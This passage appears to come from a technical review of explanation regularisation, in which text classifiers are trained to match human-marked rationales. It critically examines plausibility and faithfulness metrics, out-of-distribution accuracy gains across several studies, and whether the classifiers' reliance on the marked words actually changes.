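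The cut-off for selecting tokens matters as much. Talukdar and colleagues select every token that scores at least the median. In the example, this adds "plot" and "acted" to the selection and raises the IOU from 0.33 to 0.5. They use HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with rationales for hate speech labels, where people marked about 19% of the tokens. If half the tokens of such a post are selected, a perfect ranking gets an IOU of about 0.39 and a random one about 0.16, so the 0.26 they report for BERT is better than it looks.

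### The share of marked tokens

The table compares the example's scores with the averages over all possible orders of the seven words.

| Score | Attention | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Recall at 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| IOU of the top two words | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The attribution is clearly better than chance by AUC but hardly better by average precision. In long texts, the chance level of average precision is close to the share of tokens that people marked, and in short texts it is higher than that share. The share is about 46% in the version of SST that researchers use for ER, 19% in HateXplain and 21% in e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with highlighted words. For a text of 25 tokens, a random ranking of the tokens has an expected average precision of about 0.52 if people marked 46% of them, and 0.29 if they marked 20%.

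In *ERASER*, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.014 on reports of clinical trials, which average 4,761 tokens, and 0.594 on common-sense questions, which average 28 tokens. Attention scored 0.506 on the trial reports, far above chance, and 0.606 on the questions, barely above it.

Average precision can also reverse a comparison between datasets, because its chance level differs between them. Ferreira and colleagues measured the plausibility of last-layer attention in ordinary classifiers, trained on SST without rationales. Its average precision was 0.398 on SST and 0.277 on long film reviews, which suggests that the attention was more plausible on SST. But its AUC was 0.356 on SST and 0.700 on the long reviews. AUC is the better measure here, because an average precision of 0.398 is below what a random order would get on SST. On the long reviews, attention rollout had an AUC of almost 0.5 and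 an average precision of 0.185, so chance-level average precision there is probably close to 0.18, below the 0.277 for last-layer attention.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *UNIREX* turns into training losses, are also the usual tests of faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the attribution scores highest. *ERASER* defines

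$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. A faithful attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning a large drop without its top tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning a small drop with only those tokens. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, including Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*.)

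In the example, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70, and the top two words are "thin" and "wonderfully". Suppose the probability is 0.55 when those words are removed ("the plot is but acted") and 0.60 when only those words are kept ("thin wonderfully"). Comprehensiveness is then 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Neither calculation uses the human rationale.

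A drop of 0.15 is hard to interpret unless we know how far the probability could have fallen. Ferreira and colleagues therefore divide comprehensiveness by the drop caused by removing every token. If the classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, the largest possible drop by this measure is 0.20, and the normalised score is 0.75. If it gives an empty text 0.10, the largest possible drop is 0.60, and the score is 0.25.

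Plausibility and faithfulness can rank attribution techniques in opposite orders. *ERASER* reports the following results for one BERT-based classifier of film reviews, averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

| Technique | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
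| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three techniques, attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME is barely more plausible than random scores but has the highest comprehensiveness. The comprehensiveness test somewhat favours LIME, because LIME also estimates influence by removing words.

### Unnatural inputs and the influence of context

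The main objection to these tests is that deleting words creates texts unlike anything the classifier saw in training. If the probability drops for "The plot is but acted", the reason may be the missing words or the broken grammar. Replacing words with a mask token instead gives similar results. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens found a correlation of 0.94 between the two versions of sufficiency for BERT, across a few datasets. However, a text of mostly masks is also unusual, so this agreement doesn't answer the objection. Deleting the same number of random tokens is a better control, because it also breaks the grammar. In the *ERASER* results, random deletions lowered the probability by 0.058 on average, so broken grammar alone probably doesn't explain the drop of 0.187 with LIME. Ravuru and Srivastava's meaning-preserving edits largely avoid the problem.

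Kamp and colleagues compute sufficiency with the human rationale as $r$, so the score no longer tests an attribution. They argue that it measures the influence of the words outside the rationale, not whether the rationale is informative enough for the classifier to predict the label, and they rename it "contextual impact".

Two invented cases illustrate the argument. Suppose the classifier gives "wonderfully acted" a probability of 0.95 on its own. In "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted", the complaint about the plot lowers this to 0.70, so sufficiency is −0.25. In "this film is wonderfully acted", the probability stays at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0. The marked words are equally informative in both texts, so the difference in sufficiency comes entirely from the context. The score also varies between classifiers given the same rationales. Its dataset averages were mostly positive for BERT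 and mostly negative for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues had expected scores near zero to be associated with correct predictions, but did not find this.

### Incomplete rationales and disagreement

All plausibility scores use the human marks as the correct answer, so an attribution loses precision when it gives a high score to valid evidence that annotators left unmarked. For some of its test texts, including film reviews, *ERASER* provides new rationales in which annotators marked all the evidence.

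SST has the opposite problem. The algorithm that derives its rationales starts with the whole sentence and marks a phrase if its sentiment score is higher than that of each of its parts. When Jakobsen and colleagues asked people to mark words in SST excerpts directly, the annotators marked 29.6% of the tokens, whereas the algorithm had marked 46%. The two figures come from different samples of excerpts, but the gap is large. Much of the work on ER may therefore train and test classifiers on rationales considerably longer than people would mark.

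People also disagree with each other about which tokens to mark. *ERASER* reports a Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85 on six datasets, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For film reviews, individual annotators marked 98.9% of the tokens in the majority's selection, but only 69.3% of the tokens they marked were in that selection. These percentages overstate agreement, because each annotator's own marks count towards the majority.

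When several people mark the same text, researchers have to combine their marks. Suppose one person marks "wonderfully acted", another only "wonderfully", and a third "thin but wonderfully acted". The intersection contains one word and the union four. The attention weights in the example have an average precision of 0.50 against the intersection and 0.89 against the union, although neither the classifier nor the attribution has changed. (The AUC happens to be 0.83 in both cases.)

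Kamp and colleagues compared the union and intersection targets on HateXplain. Sufficiency was lower with the union for all four models they tested, as one would expect, because the union keeps more of the text. They also trained each model to match its attention to each target, and divided its classification F1 score by that of the same model without rationales. This ratio was higher with the union for three of the four models. For ModernBERT, it was 1.22 with the union and 1.14 with the intersection. They conclude that words that annotators disagree on are useful in training.

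The evidence that the union works better than the intersection is weak. The models trained without rationales had the same texts and labels in both comparisons, yet ModernBERT's baseline score was 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. Multiplying these baselines by the ratios gives final scores of about 0.61 and 0.62, respectively. Pythia, another of the four models, shows the same pattern. With only three training runs per setting, the union's apparent advantage may come entirely from weaker baselines.

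### Whose reasons count

Disagreement between annotators matters more if it depends on their social group. Jakobsen and colleagues analysed annotations from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). The annotators chose a label for each text and then marked the words that supported it. The researchers used only texts on which all six groups had chosen the same label, to separate differences in reasons from differences in labels.

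The groups still marked different words. On the sentiment datasets, young Black annotators agreed least with the others. The researchers compared the marks with attributions from 16 models. On sentiment, the attributions generally matched the marks of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on SST. With one of the two attribution techniques, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the average gap between a model's highest- and lowest-scoring groups was 0.054. When a model predicted a group's labels well, its attributions did not necessarily match the words that group had marked.

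A gap of 0.054 is modest, and some of it is probably noise. Each text had only one annotator per group, so individual habits are hard to separate from group differences. The highest of six averages will also exceed the lowest even if the groups don't really differ. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that models will be less robust for groups whose reasons they match poorly, but they did not test this.

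Talukdar and colleagues ask about the people whom a post targets instead of the people who annotate it. Their measure, Plausibility-EFG (for "explanation fairness gap"), is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest average plausibility:

$$\text{EFG} = \max_g \mu_g - \min_g \mu_g$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the average AUPRC for posts about group $g$. The paper computes the EFG over eight groups in HateXplain and proposes a training method to reduce it. For BERT with integrated gradients, $\mu_g$ was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. The difference is 0.11, although the paper reports an EFG of 0.08.

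The result also depends on the attribution technique. With SHAP, the same classifier had its lowest average on posts about Jewish people and its third highest on posts about refugees. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that small groups add noise. HateXplain has 7,459 annotated cases about African people but 1,294 about refugees. The formula also does not correct for chance, so if annotators mark a larger share of the words in posts about one group, that group's AUPRC will be higher even with random attributions.

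### What a high score can establish

A high plausibility score means that one attribution technique, applied to one classifier, gives higher ranks to the words that particular annotators marked than to other words, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on those words. Ferreira and colleagues' ordinary classifiers had an average AUC on SST of 0.279 with attention rollout and 0.590 with ALTI, a refinement of rollout that also considers the vectors that attention combines. The scores differed even though the classifiers, and therefore what they relied on, were the same.

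A low plausibility score is just as ambiguous, because an implausible attribution may correctly show that the classifier uses poor evidence, as in the "Spielberg" example. Replacing that attribution with a more plausible one would only hide the fault.

Plausibility scores are more informative when researchers compare two classifiers using the same technique, texts and rationales, because the chance level and any gaps in the rationales are then the same for both. For ER, higher scores from several non-guided techniques are better evidence of a change in reliance than a higher score from the guided technique.

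## Does the training improve accuracy on shifted data?

The most direct test is to train the same classifier with and without the explanation loss and compare the two versions on data from other sources. Joshi and colleagues made a broad comparison of this kind in 2022 and found large gains on some datasets. Gains in other studies were smaller or less consistent.

### Three kinds of shifted data

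For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts texts of up to 4,096 tokens, on the short film-review excerpts in SST. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the texts.

They then used three kinds of OOD test. Unseen datasets contain real texts from other sources, here Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Zaidan and colleagues' long film reviews ("Movies"). Contrast sets contain real texts that people have edited slightly to change their meaning, such as "Nolan is a great director" changed to "Nolan is an awful director". Functional tests consist mainly of short template sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors.

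The table gives the accuracy of some of the versions in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three runs in brackets.

| Training | Movies | Yelp | Amazon | SST (ID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 89.83 (6.79) | 92.07 (2.66) | 90.72 (1.36) | 94.22 (0.77) |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 95.50 (1.32) | 94.55 (0.30) | 92.02 (0.25) | 94.11 (0.38) |
| Input times gradient, squared error | 90.00 (5.63) | 92.17 (0.64) | 90.58 (0.77) | 94.29 (0.05) |
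| Input times gradient, order loss | 84.50 (10.15) | 87.95 (6.36) | 89.47 (2.71) | 94.37 (0.11) |
| Attention, KL divergence | 96.67 (0.76) | 94.58 (0.51) | 91.43 (0.71) | 94.29 (0.65) |
| *UNIREX* | 93.00 (0.50) | 92.30 (1.36) | 83.27 (6.43) | 93.30 (1.06) |

Training with rationales made almost no difference on SST itself. On Movies, guiding input-times-gradient attributions with an absolute error loss cut the error rate from 10.2% to 4.5% and made the results vary much less between runs. Guiding attention with KL divergence did slightly better.

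The results on the contrast sets support the same conclusion. Without rationales, accuracy fell 3.28 points, from 88.39% on the original film reviews to 85.11% on the edited ones. With absolute error, it fell 1.30 points, from 91.12% to 89.82%.

Results on the functional tests were more mixed. With absolute error, the failure rate fell from 59.7% to 37.5% on a logic test called "non-negatives", stayed at 2.6% for typing errors, and rose from 0.7% to 1.1% when the test changed people's names.

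The largest gains were on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Joshi and colleagues trained on e-SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers many kinds of written and spoken English. Without rationales, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels) was 46.15 on MNLI. With rationales and input times gradient, it was between 52.41 and 55.26 for five of the six losses and 46.57 for the sixth, KL divergence.

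Order loss gave the best result on MNLI but the worst on Yelp and Movies. In an experiment on hate speech, the human input was a list of identity terms for the classifier to ignore. The classifier was trained on posts from a white supremacist forum and tested on posts from the social network Gab. Order loss raised accuracy on the Gab posts from 89.43% to 92.84%, while the other four losses lowered it slightly. Someone who wants to use ER on a new task therefore can't know which loss will work unless they already have labelled OOD data.

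*UNIREX*, which trains a separate extractor to mark words, lost more than seven points on Amazon and three on MNLI. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report better accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data with *REFER*, in which all the explanation losses can train the extractor.

### How firm the sentiment gains are

The sentiment gains come from only three runs per condition. Joshi and colleagues describe the gains with absolute error as significant, but a t-test on the reported means and deviations doesn't support this if each run counts as one observation. The t-statistic is about 1.4 for Movies and 1.6 for Yelp, and it would have to be at least 2.8 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The Movies test set has only about 200 reviews, so the gain of 5.67 points amounts to about eleven reviews.

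Absolute error was also the best of six losses for input times gradient. Averaged over all six, accuracy was 90.8% on Amazon and 92.1% on Yelp, practically the same as without rationales, and 91.1% on Movies, which is 1.3 points higher. Order loss lowers these averages, but even without it the Yelp average is only 92.9%.

The choice of settings also matters. Joshi and colleagues chose theirs by how far the explanation loss fell in training, which avoids tuning on the OOD test data. They later checked other values of $\lambda$ using average accuracy over the three unseen datasets, which was 90.87% without rationales, 94.02% with $\lambda = 1$, 91.68% with $\lambda = 10$ and 94.25% with $\lambda = 100$. There is no obvious reason why 10 should be much worse than both 1 and 100, so the difference is most likely due to chance variation between runs.

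It is also unclear how the explanation loss could have had such a large effect. When the loss used absolute error, it barely fell during training, so the attributions can't have moved much closer to the rationales overall. Ferreira and colleagues later retested the method with 15 seeds and found that it does not necessarily improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

The unseen datasets may not test for shortcuts either. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was only about two points lower on Yelp than on SST, so any shortcuts it had learned did little harm there. Restaurant reviews rarely mention film directors, so a director's name is useless as a cue but not misleading. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with grey patches, by contrast, every test image contained the misleading cue. Contrast sets are closer to that experiment because each edited review keeps most of its original words, including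 any names, while its label changes. The smaller drop on the contrast set is therefore more relevant than the gain on Yelp, though it comes from the same three runs.

### Word lists and annotation time

Marking words by hand may not even be necessary for gains of this kind. Joshi and colleagues compared individual rationales with the word list that they had built from two sentiment dictionaries, using the same training excerpts for both. With absolute error, the results were:

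| Rationale | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in each text | 91.28 | 93.28 | 94.83 |
| Word list | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 |

They suggest that the list transfers better because it contains general sentiment words that also appear in other kinds of review. The individual rationales did slightly better on the contrast set, where accuracy fell by 1.30 points against 1.64 for the list, and on the functional tests, where the failure rate was 11.9% against 12.2%. These differences are too small to favour either method. If the gains are real, most of the benefit seems to come from information about which words generally express sentiment, which a dictionary already contains.

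Rationales for a small part of the training set sometimes worked as well as rationales for all of it. Joshi and colleagues reached 96.50% accuracy on Movies using rationales for only 5% of the training excerpts, choosing those on which the ordinary classifier's highest attribution scores were lowest. When they chose excerpts at random, accuracy was 92.39% with rationales for 5% of the training set, 86.22% for 15% and 89.78% for 50%. Raising the share from 5% to 15% should not push accuracy below the 89.83% reached without rationales, so these figures again show how much the results vary by chance.

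The most practical argument for ER is that it may save annotation time. Joshi and colleagues timed online workers on 200 excerpts. On average, choosing a label took 141 seconds, marking words for a given label took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. They then simulated different ways of using additional annotation time, starting from 1,000 labelled excerpts. By their estimate, 30 minutes of marking words in the existing excerpts (about 49 rationales) improved OOD accuracy as much as 24 hours of labelling new ones (about 1,850 labels).

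The benefit of adding rationales to the existing excerpts levelled off after that. With larger budgets, collecting new excerpts with both labels and rationales worked better than collecting labels alone.

The simulation assumes 98 rationales an hour, although at 110 seconds each the rate would be about 33. The same factor of three applies to the other two tasks, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the three, but a single worker would need an hour and a half rather than the 30 minutes. A more serious problem is that the estimate depends on small differences in accuracy on the same unstable test sets. It may also reflect how little extra labels help more than how much rationales do, since a classifier already trained on 1,000 film excerpts may learn little about products or restaurants from 1,850 more.

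### Language inference with 25 runs

Stacey and colleagues provide much stronger statistical evidence, averaging every result over 25 seeds. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds explanations, and guided three attention heads in the last layer.

Some of the test sets target known shortcuts. The wording of the second sentence in an SNLI pair often gives away the label, so a classifier can do well without reading the first. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a classifier given only the second sentence got wrong. HANS contains pairs for which simple rules, such as assuming that sentences with the same words agree, give the wrong answer. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to mislead classifiers. MNLI's "matched" and "mismatched" test sets differ in the sources of their texts. The last column of the table shows the relative change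 in the number of errors, calculated from the accuracies.

| Test set | Accuracy without rationales | Accuracy with rationales | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 89.77 | 90.17 | −3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | −3.8% |
| MNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | −3.3% |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | −3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | −3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | +0.6% |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI remain significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets, but the gain on HANS does not. When the researchers shuffled the rationales, accuracy on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI fell below that of ordinary training, so the effect depends on which words people marked.

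Accuracy rises by more percentage points on SNLI-hard than on the full SNLI test set, and Stacey and colleagues conclude that explanations help most with the hardest examples. But the ordinary classifier's error rate is also about twice as high on SNLI-hard. The relative reduction in errors was 3% to 4% on every test set except ANLI, including the in-distribution one, as one would expect if the classifier had become slightly better at the task in general. If the rationales had mainly discouraged shortcuts, errors should have fallen more on SNLI-hard and HANS than elsewhere.

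The attention weights changed far more than the accuracy. In the last layer of the ordinary classifier, the first sentence and the separator after it received 22.9% of the classification token's attention. Guiding all twelve heads raised this to 50.9%. This suggests that the classifier stopped ignoring the first sentence, but the modest gain on SNLI-hard makes it doubtful that its predictions changed as much.

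Joshi and colleagues' gains on MNLI started from a low baseline. Their classifier without rationales had a macro F1 of 46, while an ordinary BERT in Stacey and colleagues' experiments had an accuracy of 72%. The difference in measures probably doesn't explain a gap of 26 points. Even the best version with rationales, at 55, was well below the ordinary BERT. ER may have helped a badly trained classifier learn the task, which is useful but different from making a good classifier robust.

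Stacey and colleagues also tried a stronger model, DeBERTa. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%, a quarter of BERT's gain.

### Small training sets

Rationales should matter more when there are few labels, as Zaidan and colleagues originally argued. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues tested this on the same film reviews in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020). They judged explanations by how much these helped a student model reproduce a teacher's labels on new texts. In the relevant experiment, the teachers were people and the student was BERT. One version used KL divergence to guide the last layer's average attention. Another, called multitask learning, trained the network to predict the marked words as well as the label.

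| Training | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Guided attention | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Pruthi and colleagues found that, with guided attention, training on 600 reviews with rationales was as useful as training on 1,200 without. The gain fell from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the training set doubled, which fits the small gains that Stacey and colleagues found with 550,000 examples. Pruthi and colleagues did not test on other kinds of review, so their results are all in-distribution.

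Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, did test on OOD data, using human rationales, which they call "feature feedback". Their two methods for neural networks are not ER in the strict sense, because neither guides an attribution. One is multitask learning. The other trains an extractor to select words, then a classifier that sees only those words. The experiments used 1,200 film reviews from the same collection, five seeds, and two encoders, BERT and ELECTRA. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

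| Model and training | Film reviews (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no rationales | 85.9 | 78.1 | 86.8 | 70.6 |
| BERT, multitask | 89.9 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| BERT, extraction | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 68.6 |
| ELECTRA, no rationales | 93.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| ELECTRA, multitask | 91.8 | 75.5 | 84.6 | 72.5 |
| ELECTRA, extraction | 93.1 | 84.2 | 94.7 | 66.7 |

Extraction raised accuracy on product and restaurant reviews by up to 15.7 points, the largest gains that any of these studies report for neural networks. ELECTRA shows most clearly what advocates of ER hope for, because extraction left its ID accuracy almost unchanged. But extraction lowered both models' accuracy on tweets.

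The pattern for multitask learning is less regular. Katakkar and colleagues write that both models gained about 6 points on both Amazon and Yelp when only a quarter of the reviews had rationales. In their detailed results, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.2 points in three of these four cases, but BERT on Yelp went from 86.8% to 86.9%. On tweets, BERT scored 77.8% with a quarter of the rationales and 73.2% with all of them. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that using fewer rationales may, by chance, have improved the balance between the two losses.

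Baselines differ between papers by as much as some of the gains. Katakkar and colleagues' ordinary BERT reached 85.9% accuracy on film reviews after training on 1,200 of them, while Pruthi and colleagues' reached 81.1%, or 84.0% with guided attention. The two papers may have used different test reviews, but training details probably matter too.

The problem is more obvious with the support vector machine that Katakkar and colleagues trained by Zaidan and colleagues' method. Rationales raised its accuracy from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon and from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp, but without them it was hardly better than guessing. The support vector machine that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 3,400 film reviews reached 74.7% and 81.8% without rationales.

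On language inference, the same neural methods brought no gain on MNLI, and multitask learning lowered ELECTRA's F1 score on the matched set from 86.5 to 81.9. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the results differ between tasks because rationales single out a small set of informative words in the film reviews but not in the sentence pairs. In the reviews, annotators marked 21% of the distinct words at least once, and many of these, like "amazing", nearly always express the same sentiment. In the sentence pairs they marked 80%, and a word such as "dog" can support any label, depending on the other sentence.

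This is plausible, but their own check gives it limited support. They counted how many of the marked words had the same majority label in the new dataset as in the film reviews. On Amazon, where extraction helped a great deal, only 48% of the shared words did.

It also doesn't explain why Stacey and colleagues found gains on the same task. Katakkar and colleagues point out that Stacey and colleagues guided attention. The training sets also differed greatly in size, at 6,318 sentence pairs against about 550,000.

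### A comparison across tasks and models

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens apply one version of ER to 14 tasks from six datasets. They use binary cross-entropy to guide last-layer attention in four models with 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Pythia and GPT-Neo are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each combination of model and task has three seeds.

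Rationales raised the average F1 score in 8 tasks for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia, and 6 each for BERT and GPT-Neo. To check for consistency, the researchers resampled the three runs and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The improvement was consistent by this test in 5 tasks for BERT, 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, or 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task. In six others, the whole interval lies below the score without rationales. Intervals from only three runs are likely to be too narrow, so some of these 16 effects are probably due to chance.

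Only one of the 14 tasks involves a deliberate shift. It uses AURC-8, a collection of sentences on controversial topics such as the minimum wage, and the classifier must decide whether a sentence contains an argument. The test sentences cover the same topics as the training sentences in one version of the task and new topics in the other. The table gives the F1 scores without rationales and the factor by which rationales changed the score on new topics.

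| Model | Same topics | New topics | Factor on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.808 | 0.692 | 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 0.733 | 0.702 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 0.741 | 0.712 | 0.93 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.97 |

Training with rationales raised BERT's score on new topics to about 0.79, close to its score on familiar topics. The confidence interval for the factor of improvement runs from 1.10 to 1.18, so this is one of the clearest gains in the study. None of the other models benefited.

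Without rationales, BERT lost 0.116 when the topics changed, while the other three models lost 0.03 or less. One possible reason for the result is that only BERT learned much topic-specific vocabulary, so only BERT had a shortcut for the rationales to correct. If so, the result supports the idea behind ER, but it also means that ER helps little when a classifier already loses little accuracy on new data. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on one dataset and three runs per model.

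Weak baselines are a problem here too. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings. Without rationales, ModernBERT scored only 0.748 on SST, compared with 0.898 for the older BERT. The largest improvement in the study, ModernBERT's on HateXplain, raised its score to only about 0.61, still below BERT's 0.66 without rationales.

### Larger decoder models

The decoders in that comparison are tiny by current standards, and there is little direct evidence about larger ones. Kamp and colleagues cite related work on larger models, but it trains or uses them differently. Some studies insert attributions into the prompts of models such as Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, and report better answers. This changes the input but not the model's parameters. Another study trains the attention of Llama-2-7b, a model of similar size, to meet faithfulness criteria such as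 sufficiency, which don't require human rationales.

*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on sentence pairs to generate both a label and a written explanation, then tests it on shifted data from other datasets. But no loss acts on the model's attributions, so the results can't show whether guiding attributions works in large decoders.

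## Do the trained classifiers rely more on the rationale tokens?

Ferreira and colleagues proposed a test of whether ER makes a classifier rely more on the rationale tokens. If it does, the non-guided attributions should become more plausible too. If only the guided attribution becomes more plausible, the training has probably changed the attribution without changing the evidence the classifier uses.

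### The set-up

They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, the model Joshi and colleagues had used, on 6,920 SST excerpts, with 15 random seeds for each version. One version was trained without rationales. The others used a mean absolute error loss to match last-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient to the rationales.

The out-of-distribution test sets were 399 long film reviews from Movies and 5,000 texts each from IMDb, Yelp and the film and television section of Amazon. Only Yelp covers a different subject, so the other three differ from the training data mainly in source and length.

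Of these four datasets, only Movies has human rationales, so the researchers built a small second set, Yelp-50, for measuring plausibility. They marked the rationales in five Yelp reviews by hand, gave these as examples to the language model Llama 3 8B, had it mark 50 more, and corrected the results. They chose short reviews because two of their attribution techniques, ALTI and DecompX, take too much time or memory to run on long texts such as those in Movies.

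For each classifier, they compared the plausibility of attributions from several techniques, overall and layer by layer. For each technique, they also correlated its ranking of the words in a text between an ordinary classifier and one trained with rationales. They used the correlation between two ordinary classifiers with different seeds as the reference, because those also disagree to some extent.

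### ALTI and DecompX

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced attention rollout's even split between attention and retained content with a measurement. Their technique is called ALTI, for "aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions". Apart from a constant, the vector $y_i$ that attention produces at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one from each position $j$. ALTI scores each of them by its closeness to the total:

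$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values in a vector. Suppose the total is (4, 2), made up of (3, 1) from "thin" and (1, 1) from "acted". The total has length 6, and "thin" is at distance 2 from it and "acted" at distance 4. Their scores are therefore 6 − 2 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, so "thin" contributes two thirds. ALTI then multiplies the tables of contributions across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

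Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, point out that ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position after attention has combined them, and the final classification layer. ALTI also reduces each vector to a single number before combining layers, which loses information. DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and passes all of them through the network:

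$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of the vector at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ that comes from input token $k$. The difficult step is the activation function in the feed-forward network, which isn't linear. DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies every part by that ratio. For example, an input of 2 might consist of 3 from "wonderfully" and −1 from "thin". If the function turns 2 into 1, the ratio is 0.5 and the parts become 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to the correct output. This way of dividing the output is an approximation. With the classification layer included, DecompX gives each token a signed contribution to each label's score.

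Ferreira and colleagues compared the faithfulness of all their attribution techniques on ordinary SST classifiers. ALTI and DecompX had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so their results get the most weight below.

### Results of joint training

The classifiers trained jointly, by minimising the weighted sum of the two losses, had the following macro F1 scores in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

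| Guided technique | SST (ID) | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36 (0.48) | 91.01 (4.38) | 94.41 (0.99) | 91.20 (1.63) | 83.89 (0.89) |
| Attention | 94.33 (0.72) | 93.10 (2.44) | 95.09 (0.44) | 91.87 (1.10) | 84.10 (0.56) |
| Rollout | 94.09 (0.82) | 92.72 (2.71) | 94.77 (0.66) | 91.88 (0.99) | 84.15 (0.47) |
| Input times gradient | 94.13 (0.56) | 91.11 (3.37) | 94.72 (0.54) | 91.30 (1.44) | 84.29 (0.92) |

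Attention guidance raised the average on all four OOD datasets. Part of the gain came from avoiding bad runs, and the standard deviation on Movies fell by almost half. A t-test on these means and deviations gives t = 1.6 for Movies and 2.4 for Yelp. Only the Yelp result is significant at the 5% level, and it would not be after correcting for testing four datasets. Input times gradient with absolute error gained 0.10 points on Movies here, compared with 5.67 in Joshi and colleagues' three runs.

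The next table gives the plausibility of each attribution on held-out SST excerpts, measured by AUC.

| Guided technique | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classification layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| Rollout | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.574 | 0.586 |
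| Input times gradient | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.576 | 0.580 |

Attention guidance more than doubled the AUC of attention but barely changed most of the other scores. The exception is ALTI, which rose by 0.055. This is about twice the standard deviation between runs, which is too large to be chance with 15 seeds. However, ALTI's calculation includes the top layer, so its score can rise when attention there shifts to the marked words, even if the lower layers have not changed. DecompX, which covers more of the network, did not change. On Yelp-50, attention rose from 0.519 to 0.697, but ALTI rose only from 0.662 to 0.674, and DecompX with the classification layer went from 0.595 to 0.591.

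The other two comparisons support this. In the layer-by-layer comparison, attention guidance changed plausibility only at the top. In the other, rank correlations with ordinary classifiers stayed close to the reference for every technique except attention.

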